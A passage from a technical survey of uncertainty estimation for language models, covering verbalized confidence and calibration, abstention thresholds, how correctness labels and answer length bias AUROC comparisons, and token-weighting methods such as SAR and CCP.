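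*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that models trained to state calibrated confidence still used the same few values for right and wrong answers on programming tasks. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests this happens because reinforcement learning can only reward values the model produces, and a model that nearly always writes 95 rarely writes 40. Teaching the model to use a wider range of values before reinforcement learning improved the results.

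### What ties do to a ranking

Bunching produces ties, and a threshold can't separate tied answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and uses only two confidence values:

| Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 60 | 10 |
| 85 | 20 | 10 |

Half of all pairs of a right and a wrong answer are tied in confidence, and the AUROC is 0.625. The system can answer all 100 questions with an error rate of 20%, or only the 70 with a confidence of 95, with an error rate of 14%. It cannot reduce the error rate to 10% without declining to answer every question.

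Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show the same problem. A system that accepted only answers with a confidence of 100 would have been wrong on 21% of them, hardly better than the model's overall error rate of 22%. These figures imply an AUROC of at most 0.6, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.79 that Dai and Wang report. Their evidence on how confidence scores bunch together is therefore more reliable than their evidence on how well the scores rank answers.

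### What calibration can fix

If stated confidence is too high on average, a calibration set can correct it. The usual method, Platt scaling, fits two numbers, α and β, to labelled answers:

calibrated confidence = 1 / (1 + e^−(αz + β))

For P(True), z is the logarithm of P("A") / P("B"). If α is 0.5 and β is −0.4, a P(True) of 0.99 becomes 0.87 and one of 0.90 becomes 0.67. Any positive α keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. If a model gives 1,000 answers a confidence of 95 and 850 of them are right, calibration turns every 95 into 0.85, but it doesn't separate the 150 wrong answers from the right ones.

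The correction also depends on the questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and DeepSeek. On average, the models stated a confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. But they were overconfident on hard logic problems and underconfident on easier questions about science and reading passages. A correction fitted to the easier questions would raise confidence and worsen the overconfidence on hard ones.

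To vary the difficulty without changing the type of question, the researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers used official life tables to find the real probability. On average, models gave a 34% chance that their guess was within one year, while the real probability was under 10%.

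### Reasoning models

Reasoning before answering tends to make a model's stated confidence more useful, but it makes the answer's token probabilities less useful. On the life-expectancy questions, chat models stated an average confidence of 66.5% when the real probability was 52.8%. Reasoning models stated 53.5% when the real probability was 54.2%. They also gave round numbers less often, in 61% of replies compared with 91% for chat models.

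Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with similar models without reasoning training, all with about 32 billion parameters. The reasoning model was better calibrated in 33 of 36 comparisons. On TriviaQA, GLM-4 had an AUROC of 0.675 and its reasoning version 0.777, although their accuracy was almost the same. The published tables give identical results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, which suggests a copying error. The exact count may therefore be wrong, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on those two models.

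The improvement seems to come from considering alternatives and going back over earlier steps. Calibration improved as the reasoning went on and got worse when the researchers removed these steps. Telling a model to reason about its confidence helped less. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, asked Qwen2.5 7B, a small chat model, to state how uncertain it was about its answers to trivia and search queries. The AUROC was 0.519, close to chance, and rose to 0.662 when the model reasoned first. Training the model to state its uncertainty raised the AUROC to over 0.8.

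Reasoning doesn't fix overconfidence on very hard questions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions that most models get wrong. The model stated an average confidence of 89%, and its expected calibration error was 0.50.

### Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether a model's stated confidence estimates the chance that its answer is correct. The model first answered a question and stated its confidence, without knowing that another decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know". This let Kumaran check whether the stated confidence better predicted the answer's correctness or the model's later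 choice.

The first four models were GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B, all answering without reasoning. They answered 2,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions that Kumaran converted to multiple choice, and 500 science and mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Across these models and question sets, the AUROC for correctness was:

| Score | Lowest | Highest |
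|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Stated confidence, ten verbal grades | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Stated confidence, 0 to 100 | 0.51 | 0.68 |

For Gemma 4 on MMLU-Pro, over 98% of the numbers were 100, which left almost nothing to rank.

Verbal grades predicted the later choice better than they predicted correctness, by a median of 0.13 in AUROC. For the option's probability, the difference was only about 0.02. The larger gap could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, because confidence would predict the choice well if the model abstained whenever its confidence fell below some level. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the verbal grades that the option's probability could explain. The remainder still predicted the later choice, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness only at about chance, with an AUROC of 0.49.

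In four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, stated confidence also predicted the later choice better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 combinations of model and question set. But stated confidence had a higher AUROC for correctness than the answer's probability in four of the seven combinations where both were available, so the probability was no longer clearly the better score. For a model that answers directly, the answer's probability is therefore the better choice if it is available, while for a reasoning model both scores are worth testing.

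### Whether confidence drives abstention

An earlier study by Kumaran and colleagues, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested the effect of letting a model abstain. GPT-4o answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from SimpleQA and got 63.7% right. The researchers then added a fifth option for abstaining, with a prompt that urged caution and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, a gain of only about five percentage points.

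The probability GPT-4o had assigned to its original answer predicted whether it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. At a calibrated probability of about 77%, the model was equally likely to answer or abstain. Adding the model's stated confidence improved the prediction of abstention, even though stated confidence was worse than the probability at predicting errors.

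To test for a causal effect, the researchers changed Gemma 3's activations while it answered. They took the average difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted this difference on new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when they pushed confidence down as far as they could and 7.0% when they pushed it up, compared with 28.2% without the change.

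This is good evidence that something related to confidence affects the decision. It is weaker evidence that the model uses an estimate of its own accuracy. The researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so their intervention may have directly changed the model's tendency to abstain. Accuracy on the answered questions also varied little, from 59.2% at the highest rate of abstention to 53.7% at the lowest.

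In the last part of the study, the researchers prompted the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, but it didn't apply the number literally. When its calibrated confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of only about 46%. The same prompt had little effect on Gemma 3, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tested 20 rewordings, and 13 of them made Gemma 3 abstain on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%.

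### Stating a penalty in the prompt

Wang and colleagues tested whether models abstain more when wrong answers carry a larger penalty. Their prompt offered one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer, which they varied from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 100, answering is worthwhile only if the model is at least 99% sure. They tested ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and school mathematics problems.

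The models hardly abstained more as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Telling them explicitly to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference. The researchers then ignored the models' decisions and applied the threshold that each penalty implies to the stated confidence. For penalties of 10 or more on Humanity's Last Exam, the average scores, rescaled to make different penalties comparable, were:

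| Model | Model decides | Threshold on stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | −0.790 | −0.369 |

The threshold improved the scores of all ten models, but every score was still below zero, the score a system would get by never answering. The researchers had not calibrated the models' stated confidence, so many wrong answers passed even a strict threshold. On GPQA Diamond, where the models were right more often, nine of the ten had a positive average score across all penalties with the threshold.

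### Who should make the decision

Applying a threshold to a model's confidence score is different from telling the model to abstain when it is unsure. Raising a threshold applied outside the model can never increase the number of questions answered. An instruction doesn't guarantee this, and its effect can depend more on its wording than on the threshold it states.

Moon separated the effect of the threshold from the effect of an instruction to answer or abstain in 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The prompt gave a threshold and a matching scoring rule. At a threshold of 0.75, adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. Without the instruction, some models declined a question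 at one threshold and answered it at a higher one, which is inconsistent with having a fixed confidence in the answer. In one model, this happened on up to 40% of the questions.

Moon also tested whether the models only lacked a good estimate of their accuracy. Moon showed each model its own answer, gave it the probability that the answer was right, and asked it whether to answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, for example, the model should answer if the threshold is 0.5 and abstain if it is 0.9. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. These models were small, and larger ones may do better. Moon cites a test by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they scored worse than if they had always abstained.

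The model's own decision does contain some information, since every model in Kumaran's experiments abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones. Training could make the decision more reliable, but results so far are mixed. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* trained Qwen3 14B by reinforcement learning to choose between answering and abstaining, and found no consistent gains from the variations it tried. Fine-tuning a separate copy of the model to judge the answers worked better. Compared with a threshold on the original model's calibrated P(True), it raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate on answered questions from 23.0% to 14.5%.

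A threshold outside the model also has a weakness, because it relies on calibration that may not carry over to new questions. When Moon calibrated P(True) on the test questions themselves, an outside threshold of 0.5 clearly did better than telling the model to answer or abstain. But a threshold of 0.75 did worse than the instruction when Moon calibrated on TriviaQA and tested on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. The fine-tuned judge, also calibrated on TriviaQA, scored worse on Natural Questions than a system that never answered.

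## Testing a score fairly: correctness labels and answer length

Every AUROC in the previous sections depends on a decision about which answers were right. A typical test uses questions with reference answers. The model answers each question once, usually by greedy decoding or at a low temperature, and software computes the uncertainty scores, drawing more samples if a score needs them. Each answer then gets a correctness label, and the AUROC measures how well each score separates right answers from wrong ones.

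People rarely assign the correctness labels, because a test can involve thousands of answers from several models. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in language generation and found that 61 used automatic labels. Only 14 of those compared the labels with human judgements. The most common method was a judge model (26 papers), followed by word overlap with the reference answer (19), exact or near-exact matching (14) and similarity of embeddings (11).

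A judge model works best with a narrow task. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026), the judge only compares the answer with the reference and doesn't assess whether the answer is true. This keeps the judge's own factual mistakes out of the labels.

### How word overlap produces a label

ROUGE-L, a measure designed for summaries, finds the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the series has m words, then

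precision = m / (words in the answer)

recall = m / (words in the reference)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An answer counts as right if its F1 reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of answers that word-overlap F1 mislabels. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so only one of the answer's twelve words matches, and the answer counts as wrong with an F1 of 0.15. Another answer, "23 episodes", counts as right because its F1 against the reference "24 episodes" is 0.5.

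If the reference is a single word and an answer of n words contains it, the F1 is 2/(n + 1). At a threshold of 0.3, a correct answer passes with five words but fails with six. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, found that most reference answers in the usual question sets have only one or two words. They also found a fault in the standard software for two related measures, ROUGE-2 and BLEU. The software returns zero if either the reference or the answer has fewer than two words for ROUGE-2, or fewer than four for BLEU, so every answer counts as wrong when the reference is one word.

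### When label errors change the winner

Random errors in the labels do limited damage. If each label has the same probability p of being wrong, whatever the answer, Ielanskyi and colleagues show that

measured AUROC = true AUROC × (1 − 2p) + p

With a label error rate of p = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.85 is measured as 0.78, and 0.75 as 0.70. Both move towards 0.5, but the better score stays ahead. The formula assumes about as many right answers as wrong ones. If only 20% of the answers are wrong, the same error rate lowers 0.85 to 0.73, because many of the answers labelled wrong are actually right.

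Labelling errors that depend on the answer are more serious. Santilli and colleagues proved that the measured AUROC is too high if the labels tend to favour answers that the score treats as certain, and too low if they tend to favour answers it treats as uncertain. The size of this bias varies between scores, so it can change their ranking.

Suppose every reference is one word, and ROUGE-L labels six answers at a threshold of 0.3. One uncertainty score is the share of ten samples outside the largest cluster, and the other is simply the number of words in the answer:

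| Answer | Samples outside the largest cluster | Words | Truth | ROUGE label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 1 | right | right |
| B | 0.2 | 2 | right | right |
| C | 0.1 | 9 | right | wrong |
| D | 0.3 | 12 | right | wrong |
| E | 0.5 | 3 | wrong | wrong |
| F | 0.4 | 10 | wrong | wrong |

The sample-based score orders all eight right-wrong pairs correctly under the true labels, for an AUROC of 1, while length orders five correctly, for an AUROC of 0.625. Under the ROUGE labels, length has an AUROC of 1 and the sample-based score has 0.875. The order of the two scores reverses because ROUGE marks long answers as wrong and the length score ranks them as more likely to be wrong.

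### Replacing word overlap with a judge model

*The Illusion of Progress* measured this effect on real answers from two chat models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, to 3,610 questions from Natural Questions, 3,842 from TriviaQA and 4,150 from SQuAD. For each question, the researchers drew ten samples at a temperature of 1 and generated one further answer at 0.1. They labelled that further answer for correctness twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as the judge.

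To compare the two kinds of label with human judgement, three people marked each of 200 answers that Mistral had given to Natural Questions. Of the answers that ROUGE counted as wrong, people considered only 40% wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. Both methods caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. ROUGE's main fault was therefore to reject right answers. (The paper's text calls ROUGE's precision high at this point, but its table and abstract show that it was low.)

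The sample probably makes ROUGE look worse than it is. According to an appendix, the researchers chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. The two can't have disagreed on all 200, because they both caught 96% of the same errors, but including too many disagreements still inflates the error rates. Measured against the judge's labels on all the answers, ROUGE had a precision of 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama.

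The choice of label changed the AUROC values a great deal. For Mistral on Natural Questions, without examples in the prompt, they were:

| Score | ROUGE label | Judge label |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Eigenscore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |

Eigenscore measures how far apart the sampled answers are in the model's internal activations. Both Eigenscore and perplexity did better than semantic entropy under ROUGE but clearly worse under the judge. The paper reports that perplexity's score fell by 45.9%, but this is a percentage of the lower score, and the fall is 31% of the original 0.852. It may be better to measure both scores from the chance level of 0.5, in which case perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over chance.

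The paper concludes that performance dropped steeply for all methods, but its own results contradict this. When the judge replaced ROUGE, Llama's average performance over the three question sets rose from 0.715 to 0.725 with perplexity and from 0.751 to 0.760 with semantic entropy. The large drops were mostly in Mistral's results and in methods that use internal activations.

Mistral was probably affected more because it wrote longer answers despite an instruction to be brief. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was 7.8% according to ROUGE and 39.0% according to the judge. When the prompt included five examples of short answers, its ROUGE accuracy rose to 20.9%, while its accuracy according to the judge fell slightly to 35.8%. Examples in the prompt therefore reduce the problem but don't remove it.

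A further experiment isolated the effect of length. The researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added words but no information, and recomputed the AUROC under ROUGE:

| Question set | Original | Repeated once | Repeated twice | Repeated four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.852 | 0.935 | 0.955 | 0.964 |
| SQuAD | 0.842 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.948 |
| TriviaQA | 0.843 | 0.901 | 0.907 | 0.919 |

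This is probably because repetition makes the label depend even more on length. A three-word answer that contains a one-word reference has an F1 of 0.5. Written twice, it has six words and an F1 of 0.29, so it now counts as wrong. The paper doesn't name the score used in this experiment. The original values for Natural Questions and TriviaQA match those for perplexity in the main results, but the SQuAD value doesn't, since perplexity had only 0.516 there. The upward trend is the same on all three datasets.

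### Answer length as a baseline

Length can also predict errors when the labels are good, because models tend to write more when they are wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* tested this with the judge's labels and five examples in the prompt. The average AUROC values over the three question sets were:

| Score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
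| Length-normalised entropy | 0.759 | 0.659 |
| Eigenscore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Mean length of ten samples | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |

For Mistral, mean length did better than every other score in the table except semantic entropy. For Llama, it did worse than all of the scores that don't use length directly. Length can therefore rival several detectors, but on average it did not beat semantic entropy for either model. Mean length also requires ten samples, so compared with semantic entropy it saves only the step of grouping them by meaning, whereas the length of a single answer requires no extra computation.

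On recent reasoning models, length now predicts correctness about as well as semantic entropy does. *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) tested both scores on Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and Magistral Small, using four question sets. The number of generated tokens, most of them reasoning, had an average AUROC of 0.686, compared with 0.678 for semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

To find out what each score adds to length, Braun and colleagues sorted each model's answers to each question set into ten groups of similar length. They computed the AUROC within each group and averaged the results, giving larger groups more weight. The AUROC of length fell to 0.524, while that of semantic entropy fell only to 0.660. The two scores predict errors about equally well on these models, but semantic entropy mostly uses information other than length.

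*When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) instead controls for length by matching. It keeps only right and wrong answers that fall in the same length ranges, and on those answers length alone has an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.530. This gives one balanced test set but discards every answer without a match.

A real system can legitimately use length if longer answers are wrong more often, but that relationship changes with the questions. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) found that output length had an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 for eight models on a set of mathematics problems. On a different benchmark, its AUROC fell for all eight, by 0.079 to 0.220, and length was the least portable score in the study. Length worked equally well for reasoning models and the others, contrary to the study's prediction that it would work better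 for reasoning models.

Uncertainty scores don't always depend on answer length, even where length predicts errors. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports that the share of one model's responses with false content rose from 27% among the shortest fifth to 85% among the longest, but the uncertainty scores in the study showed no consistent relationship with length.

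A quick check is to compute the correlation between a score and answer length after removing the part that correctness explains. *The First Token Knows* (2026) did this for a confidence score based on an answer's first token. With a Llama model, the correlation on PopQA was −0.16 before the adjustment and −0.02 after it, so almost all of it arose because wrong answers were both longer and less certain. On TriviaQA it only shrank from −0.23 to −0.18, which means the score was still partly measuring length.

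### Seven kinds of label and eight scores

Santilli and colleagues tested the problem more widely, with four models of about 7 billion parameters and four question sets. They computed eight uncertainty scores and seven kinds of correctness label, and changed only the label between comparisons. The length problem was severe because the models answered in full sentences, while most reference answers were short.

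The ranking of the uncertainty scores changed with the method used to label answers as correct or incorrect. Sequence probability, perplexity and trained probes changed rank the most. Santilli and colleagues also included two baselines that only count an answer's tokens or characters. These looked competitive when the labels came from word overlap or embeddings, but ranked last when the labels came from a judge model. The researchers suggest that sequence probability's bias against long answers may have inflated its ranking in *LM-Polygraph*, which used overlap and embedding labels.

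The correctness labels were checked against four human judgements on each of 450 answers from Qwen2.5 7B. The answers were chosen at random, which gives a fairer picture than choosing them for disagreements. The two judge models, Qwen2.5 72B with a prompt and AlignScore, a small model trained to check whether two texts are consistent, agreed best with people. Labels from ROUGE and embedding similarity depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold differed between question sets. With a bad threshold, nearly all answers got the same label.

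ROUGE recall was the best of the overlap measures. It doesn't take the answer's length into account, because it divides by the length of the reference. But it accepts an answer that lists several wrong names alongside the right one, and its labels matched people's labels less closely than the judges' labels did.

Judge models can share other biases with a score. If one model both labels the answers and helps compute the uncertainty score, its mistakes affect the labels and the score. Santilli and colleagues suggest that writing style could similarly affect both judges and stated confidence. Rare words could also create a shared bias when labels are based on overlap, since they make an answer less probable and less likely to match the reference. Nobody can list every such bias in advance, which is a reason to test a score with more than one kind of label.

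### How much the choice of label can flatter a method

Ielanskyi and colleagues asked how much better a method could look if its supporters chose the label. They counted how often each score ranked in the top three across combinations of models and question sets. The reference was an average over many judge models. They then searched for the label, including its threshold, that helped each method most:

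| Score | Top three, averaged judges | Top three, most favourable label |
|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 37.5% | 68.8% |
| Lowest token probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Semantic entropy, length-normalised | 56.2% | 66.7% |
| P(True) | 25.0% | 37.5% |

With a favourable choice of correctness label, answer length would appear to perform as well as length-normalised semantic entropy does under the averaged judges. G-NLL, the summed score of the greedy answer, gained almost as much from the choice of label as any method did. All three inventors of G-NLL took part in this study, so they were also exposing a weakness in the evidence for their own method.

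A team that tries several thresholds and keeps the one that gives the clearest results is likely to favour its own method, even if it is acting honestly.

### Averaging judges, exact checks and Elo ratings

The study's first remedy is to use several judge models, compute the AUROC separately with each judge's labels, and average the results. A majority vote on each answer would instead produce a single set of labels and a single AUROC. The judges came from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek families, with two prompts and two temperatures.

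With a single judge, the standard deviation of the AUROC was as high as 0.04, so it could be off by about 0.08 in either direction, which is as large as many of the differences between methods. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten helped little further. Averaging over judges doesn't remove a mistake that they all make. The labels for the whole study cost about $40, because each judge reads a short text and replies with a word or two.

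Disagreement among judges also helps to find bad questions. The researchers read the 15 TriviaQA questions with the most disagreement and found obvious faults in most of them. One asks who became Canada's prime minister "in November last year", without giving the year. Another asks what kodkods, margays and caracals are, and its reference answer is "(Wild) at", presumably a damaged "wild cat". A third asks for the actor who played an Irishman in *The Eagle Has Landed*, but its accepted answers are names for Sutherland, the Scottish county.

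A second remedy is to use tasks that software can check exactly. Ielanskyi and colleagues used BigCodeBench, where a program has to pass a set of tests, and COLLIE, where a text has to satisfy a set of rules. On COLLIE, most judge models produced a poor ranking of the uncertainty scores, because a valid text can have a completely different meaning from the reference text. Only the largest judges, with a prompt written for the task, came close to the exact labels.

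Two other tests avoid correctness labels. One mixes in unanswerable questions and checks whether they get higher uncertainty scores. The other shuffles some of the words in a passage the model needs and checks whether uncertainty rises as it shuffles more words. Both are easy to label, but they only indirectly measure whether a score can flag wrong answers to ordinary questions, which is what a selective system needs.

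To combine so many tests, the researchers borrowed the Elo system from chess. Each combination of a model and a task is a game between two uncertainty scores, and the one with the better result wins. Every score starts at 1000 points, and the winner takes points from the loser, with more changing hands after an upset. If one score has d more points than another, its expected chance of winning is

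1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Elo ratings can compare methods that different researchers tested on partly different tasks. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a 64% chance of winning a comparison, and a lead of 400 points to a 91% chance. But the ratings don't account for the size of a win, so 0.701 against 0.700 counts as much as 0.90 against 0.60.

No score was best in every setting. G-NLL and Eigenscore did well on code, where outputs are long. P(True) did not stand out on any task. Perplexity was above average for instruction-tuned models but wasn't the best on any task. Weighting tokens by their importance to the meaning usually made results worse. On pre-trained models, all the methods did badly, and a random score had a high rating. Simple scores were competitive in many settings, especially outside question answering.

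The researchers also conclude that dividing by length hurts almost everywhere except in the shuffled-word test. Their question-answering results are less clear, because length-normalised semantic entropy reached the top three far more often than the plain version.

### Checking the judge

A judge model that agrees closely with people may still rank uncertainty scores incorrectly. Ilia and Aziz had people label 100 answers for each of 12 model and question-set pairs. They ranked seven uncertainty scores using the human labels, then again using many kinds of automatic labels, including those from exact matching, ROUGE and two judge models.

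When other correctness labels replaced the human ones, the best scores lost the most AUROC, while the weakest lost little and often gained. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, stated confidence had the highest AUROC under the human labels, at 0.92. The labels that agreed well with people lowered this by 0.11 on average, and the worst labels lowered it by 0.19. For the same model on ambiguous questions, the worst labels lowered the AUROC of P(True) from 0.79 to 0.42, which is below chance.

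Random errors explain part of this pattern, since they pull every AUROC towards 0.5 and so lower high values the most. But they can't push a good score below chance. Ilia and Aziz found that the effect of a judge's errors depends on which answers it gets wrong. Wrongly accepting answers the model was unsure of lowers a good uncertainty score's AUROC more than mistakes spread evenly over confident and doubtful answers. Two judges with the same overall agreement can therefore produce different rankings, and this happened even among the judges that agreed best with people.

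AlignScore may be an example. It agreed well with human judgments in Santilli and colleagues' test, but in Ielanskyi and colleagues' experiments it ranked the uncertainty scores differently from every other kind of label. The latter experiments used its smallest version with default settings, which may explain the difference.

The remedy is to also compute the AUROC of every uncertainty score on the hand-labelled answers, and to compare the resulting ranking of scores with the one from the judge's labels. Ilia and Aziz found that fairly few human labels were enough to tell good judges from bad ones. But they had only 100 answers per combination, so some of the rank changes in their results are likely due to chance.

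### A procedure for a fair comparison

1. **Settle the design first.** Choose the questions, the labels, any thresholds and the main measure before computing any results. This prevents an accidental search for the most favourable label.

2. **Give every method the same answers.** Generate one answer per question for labelling, and one set of samples that all the sampling methods share. If one method uses ten samples and another five, the comparison partly measures the number of samples.

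3. **Include three baselines.** They are the length of the answer in tokens, its summed negative log-probability, and one minus the share of samples in the largest cluster. Each tests a different explanation for a new method's success. A method that can't beat length may only be measuring length.

4. **Tune every method equally.** If the new method's developers choose its temperature, layer or number of samples on labelled questions, the baselines need the same opportunity. The final test has to use other questions.

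5. **Use exact checks where possible and several judges elsewhere.** Numbers, multiple-choice letters and programs don't need a judge. For free text, use about four judges from different families, and leave out any model that generates the answers or computes a score. If a method needs labelled training data, use a different judge for it. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* used Qwen2.5 32B to label its training set and Llama 3.1 70B for its test set.

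6. **Label some answers by hand.** Take 100 to 200 at random, without looking at the scores or the judges' decisions, and have two people label at least some of them to see how often people disagree. Then compare the ranking of the methods under human and automatic labels. Separately, read the questions on which the judges disagree most and remove the faulty ones for every method.

7. **Report refusals separately.** *The Illusion of Progress* counted "I don't know" as wrong, and with examples in the prompt Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 Natural Questions. A model may refuse in the same words every time, so scores based on agreement would treat these as confident errors. In a selective system they are already abstentions.

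8. **Control for length.** Give the ordinary AUROC, then the average within groups of similar length. A large drop means the method owes much of its result to length and may do worse on new kinds of questions.

9. **Give confidence intervals.** For an AUROC of 0.8 with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the usual 95% interval is about ±0.09 with 100 questions and ±0.03 with 1,000. To compare two methods, draw questions at random with replacement, recompute both AUROC values on the same draw, and record the difference. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. If it includes zero, the test hasn't shown which method is better.

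On 790 questions in *The Alignment Tax* (2026), replacing word overlap with a small judge model raised the share of answers marked correct from 25.9% to 54.6%. The AUROC of the paper's main score rose from 0.571 (95% interval 0.526 to 0.617) to 0.599 (0.563 to 0.634), which the paper presents as confirmation that label quality matters. But the intervals overlap so much that this rise could easily be chance, even though the labels changed for more than a quarter of the questions.

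## What more elaborate methods gain over the simple ones

Researchers have built dozens of uncertainty scores that extend token probabilities or sampled answers. These scores may add a weight for each token, a finer treatment of meaning, a second kind of evidence, or a small model trained on the language model's internal activations. Each addition requires more computation, more data or more access to the model.

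### Weighting the tokens that matter

To reduce the effect of filler words, TokenSAR gives more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning:

1. Delete one token from the answer and measure how similar the shortened text is to the original, from 0 to 1. The token's relevance is one minus this similarity.
2. Do this for every token, then divide each relevance by their total, so that the weights sum to one.
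3. Multiply each token's negative log-probability by its weight, and add up the results.

Suppose the three tokens of "It's Canberra" have weights of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9. If their probabilities are 0.4, 0.95 and 0.9, the plain average of their negative log-probabilities is 0.358, and TokenSAR, the weighted average, is 0.143. Swapping the 0.4 and the 0.9 makes "Canberra" the least probable token. The plain average stays at 0.358, but TokenSAR rises to 0.832.

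The full method, SAR (for "shifting attention to relevance"), also samples several answers. It raises each answer's probability if other samples resemble it:

shifted probability = P(answer) + (1/t) × Σ similarity × P(other answer)

The score is the average of −log(shifted probability), and the setting t controls the size of the shift. For example, suppose t is 1 and the samples "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "Sydney" have probabilities of 0.35, 0.15 and 0.20. The first two give the same answer, so their probabilities both rise to 0.50, and the score falls from 1.52 to 1.00. SAR computes the probabilities from TokenSAR, while a version called SentenceSAR uses the ordinary ones.

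Claim-Conditioned Probability (CCP) handles filler differently, by ignoring alternative tokens that would neither preserve nor contradict the claim. It uses an entailment model to classify the alternatives at each token. If the language model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, "Sydney" 0.1 and "located" 0.4, CCP ignores "located", which only postpones the name, and the result is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. The claim's uncertainty score is one minus the product of these values over its tokens.

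Weighting tokens by their contribution to the meaning has, on its own, gained almost nothing. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) compared one such method, TokenSAR, with perplexity on four question-answering sets and two pre-trained models, Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B. TokenSAR's prediction rejection ratio was never higher than perplexity's and at most 0.02 lower. Ou and colleagues tested another, MARS, on TriviaQA with four small models. Its AUROC ranged from 0.022 below perplexity's to 0.007 above it.

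CCP did better, especially on single claims in longer texts. Vashurin and colleagues had models write biographies of 100 people in four languages and used GPT-4 to check the claims. The AUROC values were:

| Language and model | Sequence probability | P(True) | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.74 |
| English, Jais 13B | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Jais 13B | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
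| Russian, Vikhr 7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Chinese, Yi 6B | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

CCP needs only the text the model has already written, whereas the semantic entropy procedure for biographies needs many new answers for every claim.

### Replacing clusters with a kernel

Kernel Language Entropy aims to keep the entropy formula while dropping the yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing. It works as follows:

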